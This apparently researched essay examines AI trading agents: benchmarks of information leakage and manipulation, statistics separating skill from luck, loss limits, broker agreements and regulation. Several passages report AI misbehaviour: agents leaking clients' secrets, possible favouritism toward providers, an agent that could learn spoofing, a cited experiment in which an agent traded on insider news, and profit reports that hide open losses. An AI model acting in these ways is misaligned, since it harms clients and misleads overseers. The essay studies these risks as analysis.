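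Huang and colleagues built a test of 10,298 invented cases, some based partly on real facts. In the cases about leaks, the agent bargains, pursues a complaint or deals with a gatekeeper such as a visa office. It has private facts that the other side could use. A second language model, which hasn't been given those facts, reads the agent's reply and tries to reconstruct them. A third model scores from 0 to 1 how much of each fact the second recovered, and gives more weight to more damaging facts.

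Suppose an agent is selling bonds with a face value of $1 million for a client who needs the cash by Friday. The deadline and her lowest price each have a weight of 3, and her reason for selling has a weight of 1. If the agent's reply reveals the deadline (1), hints at the lowest price (0.33) and omits the reason (0), the leakage is (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.33) / 7, or 57%. If a dealer who would have paid 97% of face value now offers 94%, the reply has cost the client $30,000.

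In the manipulation cases, the agent must choose between options, such as investments, after reading sound evidence mixed with misleading material. A choice counts as correct if it is the one the sound evidence supports.

Huang and colleagues then trained three small models with the same basic method Ye and colleagues used for forecasting. In the cases about leaks, the reward was a score for progress on the client's task minus half the leakage. During training too, leakage was measured by the other model's attempts to reconstruct the private facts. In the cases about manipulation, the reward depended on choosing correctly and giving reasons that the sound evidence supported.

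| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | not trained | 88% | not trained |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | not trained | 84% | not trained |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 6% | 59% | 71% |
| Marin 8B | 57% | 13% | 52% | 80% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58% | 19% | 54% | 66% |

The trained models' scores for progress on the task also rose, by 5 to 11 percentage points, so they did not protect the client simply by refusing to talk. The models did not switch to lying either. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model before and after training, and found false or misleading statements at similar rates, at most 3.1%. When a different model played the other side, Llama and Qwen kept more than 80% of their improvement on leakage.

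Telling a model to be loyal was less reliable than training it to be. A prompt with loyalty instructions roughly halved Llama's leakage, to 19%, but made no difference to Marin's and slightly raised Claude's. The prompt beat training in one respect, with Qwen making the correct choice in 73% of cases, compared with 66% after training.

A model can choose wrongly in the manipulation cases without having been misled. Huang and colleagues found that the trained models' remaining failures came mainly from poor reasoning from genuine evidence. The trained models also cited sound evidence much more consistently, partly because they gave fewer reasons. The tests resembled the training cases, so the improvement in real negotiations could be smaller. On a loyalty test by other researchers, though, training cut the rate at which Qwen harmed its client's interests from 42% to 12%.

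The reward also includes a judgement about how much privacy is worth. It subtracts only half the leakage, so an agent would gain by revealing up to two thirds of the private information, weighted by severity, if that moved the task forward one step on the four-level scale. A client selling a house in a hurry might want a much heavier penalty, but the developer chooses the figure before meeting her, as with the risk penalty in a trading system's reward.

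Such leaks pose little risk to most small customers trading widely held shares, because their agents send orders to a market and don't talk to the buyer. The risk is greater in negotiated deals, such as sales of bonds or private company shares.

### Whether live trading agents favour their providers

Huang and colleagues did not give the agent's provider any stake in the outcome, so their results don't show whether agents favour the companies behind them. The live records from the DX fleets and Alpha Arena don't show such favouritism either, but they would be unlikely to reveal it even if it existed. In Alpha Arena, for example, the models could trade only six cryptocurrencies and could not buy a product that paid their developers a commission.

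Favouritism can also look like good design. DX's designers reworded Terminal Pro's prompt so that the trading fee weighed less in the agents' decisions, which helped users who had asked for active trading. A platform that kept such a fee would earn more from the same change, and nobody could tell from the order records whether its designers meant to help users or to raise revenue.

A direct test would have the agent choose between two funds with identical holdings, one of which costs more and pays the provider. Researchers could run the same request with the provider's usual system prompt and with a neutral one, swapping the funds' names between runs to rule out a preference for one name. If the agent chose the more expensive fund 60% of the time with the provider's prompt and 50% with the neutral one, about 400 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. A preference that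 came from the model's training would appear under both prompts, so researchers would also need to repeat the test with models from other companies.

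## Telling skill from luck and limiting the agent

A client who wants to keep whichever agent makes the most money, regardless of its motives or those of the companies behind it, would first have to tell skill from luck, which can take decades. Until then she can limit how much the agent may lose, though every limit also reduces what a skilled agent can earn.

### How long a trading record has to be

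Suppose a manager beats a stock index by 3% a year on average, and this lead has a volatility of 6%. Dividing the average lead by its volatility gives his *information ratio*, here 0.5, which is good for a professional. Over T years, the uncertainty in his average lead shrinks to 6%/√T. The *t-statistic* divides the average lead by that uncertainty:

t = 3% / (6%/√T) = 0.5 × √T.

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as evidence of skill. A manager with no skill reaches it about 2% of the time. Solving for T gives

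years needed = (2 / information ratio)²,

which is 16 years for this manager, 64 for one with a ratio of 0.25 and 4 for one with a ratio of 1. Even after 16 years, he has only an even chance of reaching 2, because his luck may have been bad. Daily figures don't shorten the wait. They give 252 times as many observations a year, but each day's lead is far smaller relative to its volatility, and the two effects cancel out.

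Records of AI agents are just as uncertain. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six language models trade American shares in simulations of three periods: the rising market of 2026, the falling one of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Wang calculated each run's *alpha*, the return left after subtracting the part that came from holding the market or from favouring smaller companies, growth companies or recent winners. With about a year of data per run, alpha typically had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points, so an agent with a true alpha of 3% a year would need about 23 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year.

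Without that subtraction, the 2022 results would have looked like skill, because all six models lost less on average than the index fund, which fell 18.6%. But the agents held only 44% of their money in stocks that year, and keeping half of a portfolio in cash reduces losses in a falling market.

Individual decisions provide more evidence than a single yearly return. Wang compared each of the agents' 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in random stocks from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, compared with the 50th expected from agents with no skill.

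Developers can test an agent on past prices instead of waiting for a live record, but the agent may have information in the test that it would not have had at the time. One simple rule in Wang's data bought shares after good earnings headlines and sold short after bad ones. It appeared to earn 32 basis points per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, which let it trade at the 4 p.m. close on news published that evening. With the correct publication times and trades at the next opening, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The model may also have learned about the test period in training. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, it named the right direction 75% of the time.

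### Keeping the best of many attempts

Keeping the best of many versions of an agent inflates its record, just as entering 20 long shots in a contest does. Suppose each version's lead over the index is pure luck, with a volatility of 6% over a one-year test.

| Independent versions tried | Average lead of the best version | Chance that at least one reaches a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% |
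| 12 | 9.8% | 24% |
| 60 | 13.9% | 75% |

A developer can reach these numbers quickly. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, point out that four prompts and three memory settings make 12 versions, and running each five times produces 60 records. Choosing the best single run inflates the result more than choosing the version with the best five-run average, because it selects from 60 results instead of 12.

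The client can correct for this by requiring a higher t-statistic. With 12 independent versions, a threshold of about 2.9 keeps the chance of a false success near 2%, but the manager with a ratio of 0.5 would then need 34 years instead of 16. The client also needs an honest count of the attempts, including abandoned ones. Versions of the same prompt tend to trade alike, so 12 of them may amount to only three or four independent attempts, and nobody knows the exact number.

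The *deflated Sharpe ratio* makes a similar correction by comparing the winner's Sharpe ratio with the best one that luck alone would produce in the same number of attempts. Another method estimates the *probability of backtest overfitting* by repeatedly picking the best version on one part of the data and counting how often that version falls below the median on the rest. If none of the versions has skill, this should happen about half the time.

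Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of trading with language models and found none that applied any such correction. FinMem's developers chose its risk setting by the highest return in the test period. They also repeated their trials five times, which shows how much the model's random choices affect the results but doesn't undo the selection or supply a second market history. Of the ten studies with real prices and full dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. Xu and colleagues picked the studies by hand, so these counts may not represent the whole field.

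### Scoring forecasts instead of profits

Clients can also ask agents for probabilities and score those. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public contest that scores agents' probabilities on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Before a deadline, each agent publishes a code computed from its forecasts and a secret number. Rivals can't work out the forecasts from the code, so they can't copy them. The agent later reveals the forecasts and the number, and software checks that they match the code, so the agent can't change a forecast after seeing the result.

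The contest measures each forecast against the market price. If the price implies a probability b, the agent reports p, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the agent's *Alpha Score* is

(b − x)² − (p − x)².

An agent's score relative to the market is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. If the market's probability is 60% and the agent's is 80%, the agent's relative score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 when the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 when it doesn't. If the true probability is 80%, the expected relative score is 0.04. An agent that repeats the market price always gets a relative score of zero.

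The Alpha Score equals the profit a trader would make by buying 2(p − b) contracts at a price halfway between b and p. The formula sets the size of this imaginary trade, so an agent can't improve its score by betting heavily on a few questions. Real profit depends on how much the agent bets on each question and on which exchange it uses. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 57-day trial in which six models traded real money. All six lost between 16% and 31% on the exchange Kalshi, while their losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%.

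Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also calculated how many forecasts it takes to detect skill. They set a standard under which an unskilled agent has a 5% chance of passing and a skilled one an 80% chance. If q is the true probability, the number needed is

n = (2.487 / edge)² × 4q(1 − q)(p − b)²,

where the edge is the agent's true average Alpha Score. For even-chance events and forecasts that differ from the price by 15 percentage points, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, and an edge of 0.01 about 1,400. An agent whose probabilities are exactly right gains an edge of 0.15², or 0.0225, from disagreements of that size, so 0.02 already describes a very good forecaster.

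Nechepurenko and Shuvalov consider 1,400 questions a year realistic, and at that pace 350 forecasts would take three months. The manager with an information ratio of 0.5 would need 25 years to meet the same standard, but most of that difference comes from the assumptions about the forecaster. An edge of 0.02 on 1,400 unrelated questions a year corresponds to an information ratio of about 5, which almost no fund manager achieves. A trader with that much skill who placed equal bets on every question would also demonstrate it quickly.

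The published leaderboard comes from a simulation that uses the names of real models as placeholders, so it doesn't show which of them forecasts best. Live results could also mislead. Several questions about one election test an agent more like one question than several. A developer could also enter many agents, since anyone can register one under a new address, and advertise only the one that did best. Even a good forecasting record doesn't show that an agent will choose sensible position sizes.

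### Comparing agents fairly

Barton and colleagues drew up rules for judging trading agents after some of their own findings about the two DX fleets did not hold up. Their first rule is to count market days instead of trades. If 50 agents buy bitcoin on a day when it rises 3%, they make 50 profitable trades, but the market has moved only once. This correction, which also widened the margin in the comparison with retail traders, reduces 6,400 positions to the equivalent of about 1,000 independent ones. Two of the withdrawn findings had each identified a group of agents as the only profitable one, but neither survived a check of which days the groups had traded.

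Another rule is to run identical agents first and measure how much their results differ. In one DX comparison, identical prompt templates produced results about $3,500 apart. If a new prompt beats the old one by $2,000, a client has no reason to prefer it if two copies of the old prompt can differ by more than that. Starting time also affects results. The same set-up made $21 on one schedule and lost $88 on another offset by 15 minutes. In Wang's simulations, two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

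Checking results repeatedly also creates false successes. A *p-value* is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect, and researchers often treat anything below 0.05 as significant. As data came in, one of the DX group's p-values went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. A client who checks every week and commits the first time the results look convincing will often commit to an agent that was only lucky.

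A client who judges an agent by its completed orders, which Barton and colleagues trust over the agent's own profit figures, also has to count positions that are still open. If an agent sells six holdings at a gain of $50 each and keeps four that are down $200 each, it can truthfully report $300 of profit and no losing trades, although the account is down $500.

### Which part of the system earned the money

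A good return may have nothing to do with the AI. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models read company news and assess the economy in separate roles, and ordinary code picks ten stocks that have recently risen. If a model's answer is missing or unusable, a fixed rule called a *deterministic fallback* replaces it. From 11 March to 28 August 2026, the system's simulated-money account gained 34.5%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%.

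The account ran on the fallbacks for the whole period, so the language models contributed nothing to the result. A client who saw only the account's return and a description of the system could easily have credited the models. The account also took much more risk than the fund. Its largest fall from a peak was 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for the fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower.

Jia and colleagues then replayed the period with the models switched on. Letting the economic role decide how much cash to hold raised the return by 3.1 percentage points over the version without models. A rule that always held 5% in cash raised it by 3.3 points and needed no extra computing. The model recommended the same action on 113 of 117 days, and that action led to 5% cash. Neither gain was distinguishable from zero. The replays are also imperfect, since the version without models returned 25.8 points more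 than the real account did over the same dates.

An agent's explanations are not enough to tell skill from luck either. The agents in Wang's simulations gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, but their returns didn't change significantly when Wang removed the headlines or gave them headlines about the wrong companies. Both tests change one part of the system and leave the rest alone, and a client can ask a provider for the same kind of comparison. She should also ask for a log showing whether each decision came from a model or a fallback, which Jia and colleagues have since added.

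### Limits and their cost to a skilled agent

Proving skill takes so long that most clients will have to hire an agent without proof, but they can still limit how much the agent may lose.

#### Position caps

A *position cap* limits how much of the account can go into one investment. Suppose an agent with $2,000 believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and contracts that pay $1 if it happens cost 60 cents. Under the Kelly rule, the agent would stake half the account, and if it is right about the probability, that $1,000 earns $333 on average. A 10% cap reduces the stake to $200 and the average profit to $67, but it also reduces the loss if the event doesn't happen from $1,000 to $200. A cap therefore reduces a skilled agent's profit most on the investments with the highest expected returns.

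A cap on each holding doesn't prevent an agent from buying several assets that fall together. Jia and colleagues capped each stock at 25% of the account but set no limit for any industry, and the account still fell by more than a quarter. A cap in dollars also allows the same stake in a volatile asset as in a stable one. Barton and colleagues recommend having the order code reduce leverage as volatility rises.

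#### Separate accounts

A separate account, like the one Robinhood requires, limits the loss to the deposit as long as the agent can't borrow. The limit fails if the customer refills the account after every loss. A separate account also prevents a skilled agent from managing the customer's money as a whole. If she has $50,000 of chip shares elsewhere, an agent with $2,000 can see the danger in that holding but can't sell any of it. Two agents in separate accounts may also make opposite trades, one buying a share while the other sells it, so she pays trading costs twice and her total holding stays the same.

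#### Approval of each trade

Approval lets the customer stop an obvious mistake, but it takes time and attention. The most active agents in the DX fleet that traded memecoins made almost 50 trades a day. Delay can also erase any advantage the agent has. In Wang's 2026 data, prices had absorbed the news within an hour of a headline, leaving no measurable move to profit from. Approval also mixes the customer's choices into the agent's record, so she needs to track the trades she refused too.

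A customer could require the agent to get her approval for only the riskiest orders. Barton and colleagues tested this idea on past positions, 205 of which had ended in liquidation. A statistical model that flagged the riskiest tenth caught 57 of these. Adding a small language model's reading of the order raised that to 71, a result they call provisional. With the better version, the customer would have had to review about 640 orders, eight out of nine of which did not end in liquidation.

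#### Stop orders

A *stop order* sells automatically once the price falls to a set level, though after a sudden drop it may sell for less. A *target* sells automatically after a set gain. Neither can create an advantage. If a price moves at random, a stop 2% below the purchase price will trigger before a target 4% above it two times out of three. Two losses of 2% cancel one gain of 4%, so on average the trader loses the trading costs.

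Fixed exit rules can still help an agent that chooses its exits badly. In the DX fleet, which traded perpetual futures, 43% of positions were at least 3% ahead at some point in the first 24 hours, and almost half of those closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues replayed the positions with a fixed 2% stop and 4% target instead of the agents' own exits. This improved results by 39 basis points per position ($19.50 on a $5,000 position), with an uncertainty range of 21 to 57 basis points. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the fleet profitable, and even the best lost 9.5 basis points per position.

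The same stop could cost an agent that can predict prices most of its profit. Suppose the agent correctly expects a cryptocurrency to rise 10% over the next week, while the price typically moves 1.75% an hour in either direction. With the 2% stop and 4% target, most trades end within hours, and in a simple random-walk model the average gain falls from 10% to less than 0.2%. The agent could buy again after each exit, but it would pay trading costs every time.

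A stop on the whole account, such as the one Coinbase offers, can also halt a skilled agent. An agent that earns 10% a year on average with 20% volatility has about a 16% chance of taking the account 20% below its starting value at some point in the first year. For an agent with the same volatility and no skill, the chance is about 30%. The stop limits losses in both cases, but the customer can't conclude from a triggered stop that she hired a bad agent.

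#### Limits in the prompt

Asking the model to think about danger is a weak substitute for a limit in code. The DX agents had to calculate and state how far the price was from liquidation, but they did not have to act on that number, and stating it did not make them trade more safely.

Instructions that name a specific action work better. Wang added a rule to a GPT-5.6 Luna agent's prompt, telling it to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain or hostile. With the rule, the agent held less in stocks in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points, and its largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. In a year when the market rises 12%, holding that much less in stocks would lower a skilled agent's return by about 3.6 points, before counting interest on the cash.

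## Who answers for the agent's trades

Even an agent with tight limits can lose a client's money through disloyalty or carelessness. The client can usually sue a human agent. When the agent is software, the client bears the loss under the customer agreements of 2026, and regulators have not settled what the broker or the model's developer owes the client.

### How the law treats a human agent

Besides the duty of loyalty described earlier, a human agent owes the client reasonable care. If the agent breaks either duty, the client can sue for the resulting losses. American investment advisers and brokers also owe duties of care and loyalty under federal rules, as Manabat explains in *Artificial Insider*, a Georgetown law note.

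Outsiders can generally treat an authorised agent's acts as the client's own. If the agent buys a share and its price falls, the client can't return it to the seller. Brokers take the same view. Under Ally Invest's *Customer Agreement*, a customer accepts that every order is her own decision or her authorised agent's. The client therefore bears the loss first, and can recover it from the agent if he broke his duty.

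If the agent works for a brokerage firm, the firm must also supervise him. National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons* lists common kinds of misconduct, such as unauthorised trading and *churning* (trading a customer's account heavily to earn commissions). A firm that discovers serious misconduct must find out its cause, its extent and the harm to customers. Regulators can fine the employee or bar him from the industry.

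Software can't pay damages or lose a licence, so a client whose AI agent fails her has a claim only if a court finds that a company behind the agent owed her a duty. Her own responsibility for the trades is the same whether the agent is a person or software. So is the firm's duty to supervise, but it is unclear how far that duty covers an outside model she connected herself.

### What customers agree to

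Robinhood tells customers that they assume all risk for their agents' orders, and that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the outside agents they connect. Finder compared five platforms' disclosures and found that all leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

| Service | What the customer accepts | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | All risk for the agent's trades | Separate account, notice of every trade |
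| Public | Sole responsibility for checking instructions and judging whether they suit her | Approval of each agent before it starts |
| SoFi's Composer | The final decision on every trade | Rules she sets and can test on past prices |
| Coinbase for Agents | Full responsibility for trading | Separate account, limits on capital, assets and trade size |
| Webull | Responsibility for verifying orders and monitoring positions | No separate account described |

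Coinbase also offers a separate adviser, registered with the SEC, that owes customers a fiduciary duty and needs their approval before it acts. Its customers still accept full responsibility for their trading.

Under Public's unusually detailed *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, the customer describes a set of recurring transactions, and the software turns her description into confirmation screens that she must check before activating the agent. After that, Public doesn't warn her or wait for her consent before a trade. If the agent departs from her instructions, she must act immediately to limit the loss.

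Public accepts no liability for damages related to the software's output, including how the software interprets her instructions. It caps most other liability at what she paid for the service in the previous twelve months. If she paid $120 and a fault covered by the cap cost her $5,000, she could recover at most $120. She must also cover Public's losses and legal fees from claims over her use of the service. These limits apply only as far as the law allows, so a court could set some aside.

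Robinhood's claim that it doesn't control the agents fits an outside system better than the agent it now offers in its own app. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested that agent before its release, separates the language model from the tools, memory and interface around it. Robinhood provides the surrounding platform but attributes the agent's output to the model. This division is hard to maintain because, in the DX records, the list of assets shown to the agents influenced which assets they chose. Whoever writes such a list therefore has a part in the choice.

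The testers also accepted responsibility for every trade made while approval was off. They could set tasks to run as often as once a minute, or 480 times during eight hours of sleep. Pausing a task didn't cancel orders that Robinhood had already received.

Investor insurance doesn't cover losses from an agent's bad trades. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 for cash, when a brokerage firm fails and customers' assets are missing. If the firm is solvent and an agent turns $2,000 into $800 by buying the wrong share, SIPC doesn't cover the $1,200 loss.

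### Who has a reason to prevent errors

These agreements give the customer a strong reason to be careful, but she often can't prevent the error. Suppose a broker has 150,000 agentic accounts, and a fault in its order code costs one customer in 100 an average of $100 a year, or $150,000 in total. The broker could prevent $100,000 of that loss by spending $30,000 a year.

Under terms like these, the broker saves none of that money. Its main reason to act is that annoyed customers may leave. If one affected customer in ten leaves and each departure costs the broker $100, the repair keeps 100 customers and saves the broker $10,000, which isn't enough to give it a financial reason to pay for the repair. If the broker had to refund half of the losses from the fault, the repair would save it another $50,000 and be worthwhile.

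Refunding every loss would create the opposite problem. A customer could tell her agent to take an even bet of $1,000. She would keep the winnings if the bet won and claim a refund if it lost, gaining $500 on average at the broker's expense, much like a fund manager who shares only in gains.

A better division would make each party pay for what it controls. The customer would bear market losses and the results of her own instructions, the broker would pay for faults in its data and order code, and the developer would pay for defects in the model. But someone has to establish which of these caused the loss. In Adoni (2026), *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, the lawyer Christiana Aristidou argues that the outcome of a dispute may depend mainly on whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. That would require a record of the customer's request, the data the agent saw, the version of the model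 that acted, and any warnings or blocks.

The broker often keeps much of this record, even though it could lose money if the record shows that its software was at fault. A customer who can export the log is in a better position than one who must rely on the broker's description of it.

### The American response

FINRA's 2026 regulatory report named autonomous agents as a top concern and warned about badly designed reward functions, according to Finder. FINRA expects firms to set up their own framework for supervising such tools or managing the models' risks. But a broker that uses an outside model may have no access to its reward function, in which case the broker can only test how the model behaves.

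FINRA has not written separate rules for AI. In October, its chief information officer, Steve Randich, said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He also wanted identifiable people in each firm to be accountable for AI processes and expected this to matter more as agents became more autonomous.

Existing rules are easy to apply when a firm's own agent trades for its customers, but harder when the customer brings the agent. Seven members of the House Financial Services Committee, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC about this on 23 June, a few weeks after Robinhood's launch. Their thirteen questions included whether using a third-party agent relieves a broker of any of its duties, such as supervision and getting customers a good price. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register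 as a broker or adviser, what liability developers bear, and whether Congress needs to pass new law.

The members asked for written answers by 31 July. Finder took its readers through the five platforms' terms and then reported that no public reply had appeared. The letter also urged the SEC to revisit the rule it proposed in 2023, after the Schwab case, on conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics, including conflicts that might be built into a model's design.

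The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Manabat notes that its definition of the technology was broad enough to include Microsoft Excel, which helps explain how much it would have required of firms. Existing duties still apply, but the withdrawal ended a proposed rule aimed directly at software that favours the firm. The SEC has not promised a replacement. *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for guidance, which might come too late.

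### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has also chosen to apply existing rules. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October 2026 that the FCA was not yet seeking new powers over AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). He acknowledged that tools that give general information rather than a personal recommendation fall outside regulation, and that Parliament may eventually need to change that boundary.

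Six days later, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, which Rusu (2026) presented in a speech for the regulator, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) explains that firms using AI remain responsible for what happens to consumers. The FCA also expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA found that some firms added controls only after they started using a system, which left gaps in accountability.

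Consumers may not know where this protection ends. The Paypers reports that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest, but only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they act on a general-purpose model's advice.

On 24 November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that some agents may need authorisation at launch and others later, as their functions change. The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, borrow or make investment decisions. It also plans to develop a framework with other regulators and AI laboratories, which would cover an agent's identity, the authority its client has given it, and who is accountable for it.

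The Bank of England is considering a different kind of control. According to Adoni, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June that human approval was unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading, and mentioned kill switches and circuit breakers. A retail customer can switch off an agent with little harm, but the economist Jon Danielsson (2025) warns in *AI and financial stability* that a bank may find it much harder because its other systems may depend on the AI.

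The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, issued a supervisory briefing on AI-based algorithmic trading in February 2026. Aristidou told Adoni that the EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents and doesn't classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. Existing rules on algorithmic trading could still apply when an agent chooses the price, quantity or timing of an order.

### Proving intent when software decides

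American law on insider trading rests largely on Rule 10b-5, a general ban on securities fraud that doesn't mention insider trading. Manabat describes the two main theories that courts have built on it. Under the first, company insiders must disclose confidential information or refrain from trading on it. The second, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1997, extends liability to outsiders who take such information in breach of a duty to its source. To prove fraud under the rule, the SEC must also show that the defendant intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless.

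Hall points out in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* (2026) that securities laws often assume an identifiable human who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control. That assumption is hard to apply to the customer whose agent secretly traded on takeover news. She didn't know about the news, her broker only passed on the order, and the model's developer had never seen her account. Prosecutors could charge a human trader who had the same information as the agent, but they can't charge the agent because it is software.

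*Spoofing* is a form of market manipulation in which a trader misleads others by placing orders they intend to cancel. Honest traders cancel orders too, so a spoofing case depends on what the trader intended. An agent could learn through training that it can buy more cheaply if it first places large sell orders and then cancels them. Its order record would look like a spoofer's, but no person would have planned the deception.

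Manabat argues that existing law covers only part of this risk. Prison, fines and shame deter people but not AI systems. Courts have also disagreed about unusual cases, such as that of a hacker who traded on an unreleased earnings report. A district court found him not liable because he owed nobody a duty, but an appeals court reinstated the SEC's complaint in 2009. Manabat doubts that the SEC would bring a traditional insider-trading case over an AI agent that obtained such information by hacking, although he expects some liability under other parts of securities law.

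Manabat proposes that each firm adopt a written policy requiring frequent audits, human approval of every action the AI selects, and guidance on prompts that avoid putting models under pressure. In SEC v. Panuwat, a court used a company's insider-trading policy as evidence of the duty an employee had breached, and Manabat suggests that an AI policy could serve the same purpose. But that could discourage firms from writing strict policies, since regulators could enforce each promise in them.

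Others see less of a gap. Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, told Adoni that whoever gives an agent permission is responsible "as though you did it yourself". Aristidou added that blaming the AI is no defence to inadequate surveillance. Robinhood's agreement with its testers similarly made them responsible for manipulative trading patterns, even unintended ones.

Gerber's rule works well for deciding who is responsible for a losing trade, but neither it nor a contract between a customer and her broker can establish the intent that a fraud case requires. Aristidou's point is stronger because a regulator can punish a firm for weak surveillance without proving that anyone meant to manipulate the market.

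A customer's intent is much easier to prove if she reads in the log that her agent has been placing and cancelling orders to move the price, and then leaves it running. A rule that depends on her knowledge therefore gives her a reason not to read the log, unless courts treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness.

### Whether penalties still work

In a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann describe financial supervision as a principal-agent problem in which the supervisor is the principal and the bank is the agent. Fines, damaged reputations and lost bonuses give the bank and its staff reasons to act in society's interest.

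When the bank delegates decisions to AI, it adds a second principal-agent problem to the one between itself and its supervisor, because it must control a system whose decisions it generally can't explain. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the usual penalties fail to control the AI because they mean nothing to an algorithm. Responsibility is also hard to assign among the bank, its executives, the vendor and the model's developers. Enforcement may then punish the wrong party or encourage firms to keep their systems opaque.

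The insider-trading experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn has been cited as evidence that AI ignores punishment. Later experiments complicate that claim. In a study by Onyame and colleagues, single agents broke the law less often when the prompt described a higher risk of detection. A real fine deters an agent only if someone includes it in the prompt or the training.

The usual reply is that a fine doesn't need to influence the AI, because it reaches the firm that chose and configured it. Suppose a regulator detects a share d of violations and fines the firm F for each. Controls that cost c a year reduce the yearly chance of a violation from v₀ to v₁. Leaving aside any profit from the violations, the firm has a financial reason to pay for the controls if

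c < d × F × (v₀ − v₁).

Suppose a violation has a 50% chance of being detected and carries a $4 million fine. The firm would spend up to $160,000 a year on controls that reduce the chance of a violation from 10% to 2%. If its best controls reduce the chance only to 9%, it would spend no more than $20,000. The amount depends on whether the firm knows how to change the AI's behaviour, not on the AI's attitude to the fine.

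Even then, the fine affects whether the firm uses the agent at all. Without controls, the expected fine is $200,000 a year, so a firm that earns less than that from the agent would do better to drop it. Both effects are weaker when responsibility is hard to assign. If the chance of a successful penalty falls to 10%, the most the firm would spend on the better controls falls from $160,000 to $32,000. Regulators could partly correct this by fining firms for keeping inadequate records, whether or not they can prove a violation.

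Regulators can already punish weak controls, as a case that did not involve AI shows. FINRA fined a brokerage firm $4.2 million on 5 November 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering* (2026). FINRA alleged that the firm failed to investigate in time an account that had generated nearly 13,000 alerts for possible manipulation. It also alleged that the firm, which relied on outside vendors for identity checks, approved more than 120,000 accounts without properly verifying who the customers were. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

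Using a vendor did not protect that firm, and using an outside model may not protect a broker either. But the penalty came more than three years after most of the conduct. Even if the whole fine had been for the unverified accounts, it would have been less than $35 per account.

A regulator can exclude a dishonest broker from the industry, but barring the agent itself would be difficult because a developer can replace a banned model with a similar one under a new name. A ban could also affect many firms at once. Adoni counted ten major brokers and platforms that let customers connect AI agents, and nine of them allowed Claude.

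The reply is weakest for a customer who connects an outside model to her own account. She might be penalized because she chose and configured the agent, but she can't audit or retrain the model. If she has $20,000, a $300,000 fine deters her little more than a $20,000 fine would. The developer has more money and more control over the model, but according to Foster and Sherman, AI developers have so far operated largely outside securities regulation.
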